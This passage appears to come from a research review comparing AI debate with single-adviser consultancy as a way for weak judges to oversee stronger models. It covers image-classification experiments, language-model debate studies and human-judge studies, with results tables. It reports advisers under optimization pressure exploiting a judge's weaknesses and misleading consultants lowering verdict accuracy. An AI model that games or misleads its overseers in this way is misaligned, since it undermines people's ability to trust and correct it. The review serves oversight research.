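The researchers varied the pressure with quantilizers, which pick at random from the best options instead of always taking the best one. At the lowest pressure, every set of cells was equally likely, so the adviser named the class with the highest average score. At the highest, both players made the best possible moves. The researchers used handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). They also made a version of each dataset without the simple statistical differences between classes, so that a linear classifier could only guess. The table shows how often the adviser named the correct class. The debaters took turns choosing one cell at a time.

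| Images | No selection | Consultancy, full pressure | Debate, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the pressure rose, the lone adviser's accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Accuracy in debate ended between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the level without selection. The opponent therefore prevented most of the loss but did little to raise accuracy. With each arrangement at its best level of pressure, debate led by only 0.4 to 2.9 points.

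The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the adviser away from rare sets of cells that misled the judge. If ten of the 58,905 sets make the judge confident in a wrong class, a lone adviser that searches all of them will find one. But if the adviser chooses two cells and the opponent then chooses two, the opponent has 561 possible replies and can avoid completing a misleading set, so the adviser has to choose cells that support its class whatever the opponent adds.

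This explains the stability without the argument from complexity theory. The opponent limited selection from the tail, much as a quantilizer does. The judge could have gained much more from well-chosen evidence, since the four most helpful cells from each image would have let it recognize nearly all the MNIST digits.

An adviser's accuracy can also differ from the judge's. On five of the six sets of images, the judge in consultancy became more accurate as the adviser found clearer cells, then less accurate as the adviser began to exploit the judge's weaknesses. When each arrangement was at its best level of pressure, the judge was more accurate in consultancy than in debate on four of the six sets. In debate, the opponent chose two of the four cells to cause doubt. So a rival can make the adviser's answer more trustworthy but the evidence harder for the judge to interpret.

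Random evidence was unusually helpful in this setting. The judge recognized only 61% of MNIST digits from one random set of cells, but averaging its guesses over all the sets raised its accuracy to 93.5%. A developer could therefore get good answers without letting anyone select the evidence. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot, and averaging people's guesses about them might favour the wrong answer. Debate would then have to help the judge find useful evidence as well as prevent harmful selection.

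### Judges that learn from what they see

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on earlier transcripts but never on the speeches of the models trying to persuade it. The image researchers also tested judges that kept learning. At each step, the advisers made their best moves against the current judge, which then saw the true class and adjusted its scores before the next step.

With these judges, debate gave no meaningful advantage. When the judge could see which class the adviser had named, the lone adviser was right 94.4% of the time on MNIST, versus 94.1% in the best version of debate. On the altered FashionMNIST images, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. When the judge saw only the cells, its own accuracy on MNIST was 95.8% with a lone adviser and at most 92.3% in debate.

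A judge that could see the adviser's claim learned to believe it most of the time. The adviser still couldn't name whatever class it liked, because the judge also learned to give a low score when the cells contradicted the claim. The risk of being caught was apparently enough to keep most claims honest without an opponent.

Part of the lone adviser's improvement may have come from weaker optimization pressure. Against a frozen judge, it searched all 58,905 sets of cells and was right only 50.6% of the time on the altered FashionMNIST images. Against a trained judge, which could also see the claim, it searched a random sample of 1,296 sets. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the recovery came from training the judge. The comparison between debate and consultancy is fairer because both used the same search budget.

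Some debate rules also created new problems. In one version, the opponent had to name a class too, and its score was compared with the adviser's. The two often named the same class, which left neither with a reason to reveal useful cells. When the judge couldn't see their claims, its accuracy on MNIST was about 58%, slightly below its accuracy with random cells. The researchers suggest letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells are visible.

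They argue that debate experiments should train the judge, because the theory assumes a judge limited only by computing power, not one with fixed weaknesses. Anthropic had described a similar design for language models in 2023, in which the judge learned from questions whose answers the experimenters knew. The main difficulty is that this training requires known answers, while debate is most useful to developers on questions that nobody can easily check. A trained judge would therefore have to apply what it learned from checkable questions to the others.

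The image result may also depend on how little the judge could do with the evidence. The researchers let the players attach a one-bit signal to each cell as a very simple argument, but the players mostly used the signals to repeat the adviser's claim, and accuracy barely changed. Arguments in ordinary language can explain why evidence matters, so a more capable judge might gain more from an opponent.

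### Debate at a fixed level of pressure

Other experiments compare debate with a lone adviser without making either more persuasive. They can't show what optimization does, but they help explain when a rival's arguments improve a verdict.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text and images. When they assigned the consultant's side at random, debate led to more accurate verdicts on every kind of task. They also compared open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its side, with a form of debate in which one debater chooses and the other must oppose it. Judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate, so random assignment doesn't account for all of debate's advantage. Debate's gains were smaller when the judge could already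 see the relevant evidence.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave both participants more freedom. A stronger model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for its answer, while a critic could agree or disagree. The study compared this setup with open consultancy, which had no critic. It measured the judge with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying correct and wrong answers.

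Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. One judge that did not benefit significantly, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer for itself in 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from consultancy but only 31% of those from debate, where it tended to summarize what the participants had said. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

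In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected hardly changed. This would raise the ceiling on best-of-N accuracy with a pass or fail rating. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the judge instead accepted 32% of wrong answers, the ceiling would rise from 69% to 74%. However, the experiment didn't train models to exploit the judge or the critic, so the improvement might not last under optimization pressure.

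The critic's first statement provided almost all of the benefit. Judges who read further rebuttals gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues also found that replies had a small effect, but Kenton and colleagues later found that a reply helped a very weak judge during training. Replies may matter more once a critic has learned to mislead.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people who already had strong views about COVID-19: 34 who accepted mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. GPT-4o argued assigned sides of 121 factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones, using real web sources. Participants could ask questions over three rounds.

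| Participants | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% and 60.0% | 63.2% and 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% and 55.9% | 64.2% and 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% and 64.3% | 62.0% and 69.0% |

The difference between debate and consultancy was not significant for the sceptics. It was large for people with mainstream views, mainly because they abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

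The consultancy and debate groups weren't fully comparable. All 68 people did consultancy first, then the researchers chose 51 of them for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate group started with almost the same accuracy as the consultancy group, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but its members may have been better at using the arguments.

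The assigned sides also matter here. Based on Rahman and colleagues' figures, people were right about 84% of the time after hearing a consultant defend the correct answer and 37% after hearing one defend the incorrect answer. If people responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, the consultant would have to choose correctly about 70% of the time to match debate. A consultant that chose correctly more often than that would do better than debate, while one trained to choose whatever people found convincing might do much worse.

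The researchers repeated the comparison with claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. A misleading consultant sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debate had steadier results. Nearly all the experiments that raised optimization pressure used AI judges, so their results may not apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people and models respond differently.

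### The experiments compared

The experiments that varied pressure come first.

| Experiment | Pressure | Adviser's side | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Best-of-N and revision | Assigned | Frozen | Accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Self-play training | Assigned | Trained beforehand, then frozen | Up 4 points in debate, no clear trend in consultancy |
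| Reedi and colleagues | 20 rounds of prompt selection | Assigned | Frozen | More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts; no lone adviser |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Free | Frozen | Lone adviser peaked at 72.6% and declined; debate peaked at 74.7% and held |
| Image experiment | Quantilizers, up to optimal play | Free | Frozen | Lone adviser fell 3.1 to 22.8 points; debate ended 4.0 below to 1.8 above no selection |
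| Image experiment | Best of 1,296 sampled plays, not varied | Free | Trained | No meaningful difference (94.4% alone and 94.1% in debate on MNIST) |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Not varied here | Both tested | Frozen | Debate did better with assigned sides; judges accepted fewer wrong answers with free choice |
| Elasky and colleagues | Not varied | Free | Frozen | Debate gained 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models and nothing for two |
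| Rahman and colleagues | Not varied | Assigned | People, not trained | 70.1% in debate and 60.0% in consultancy |
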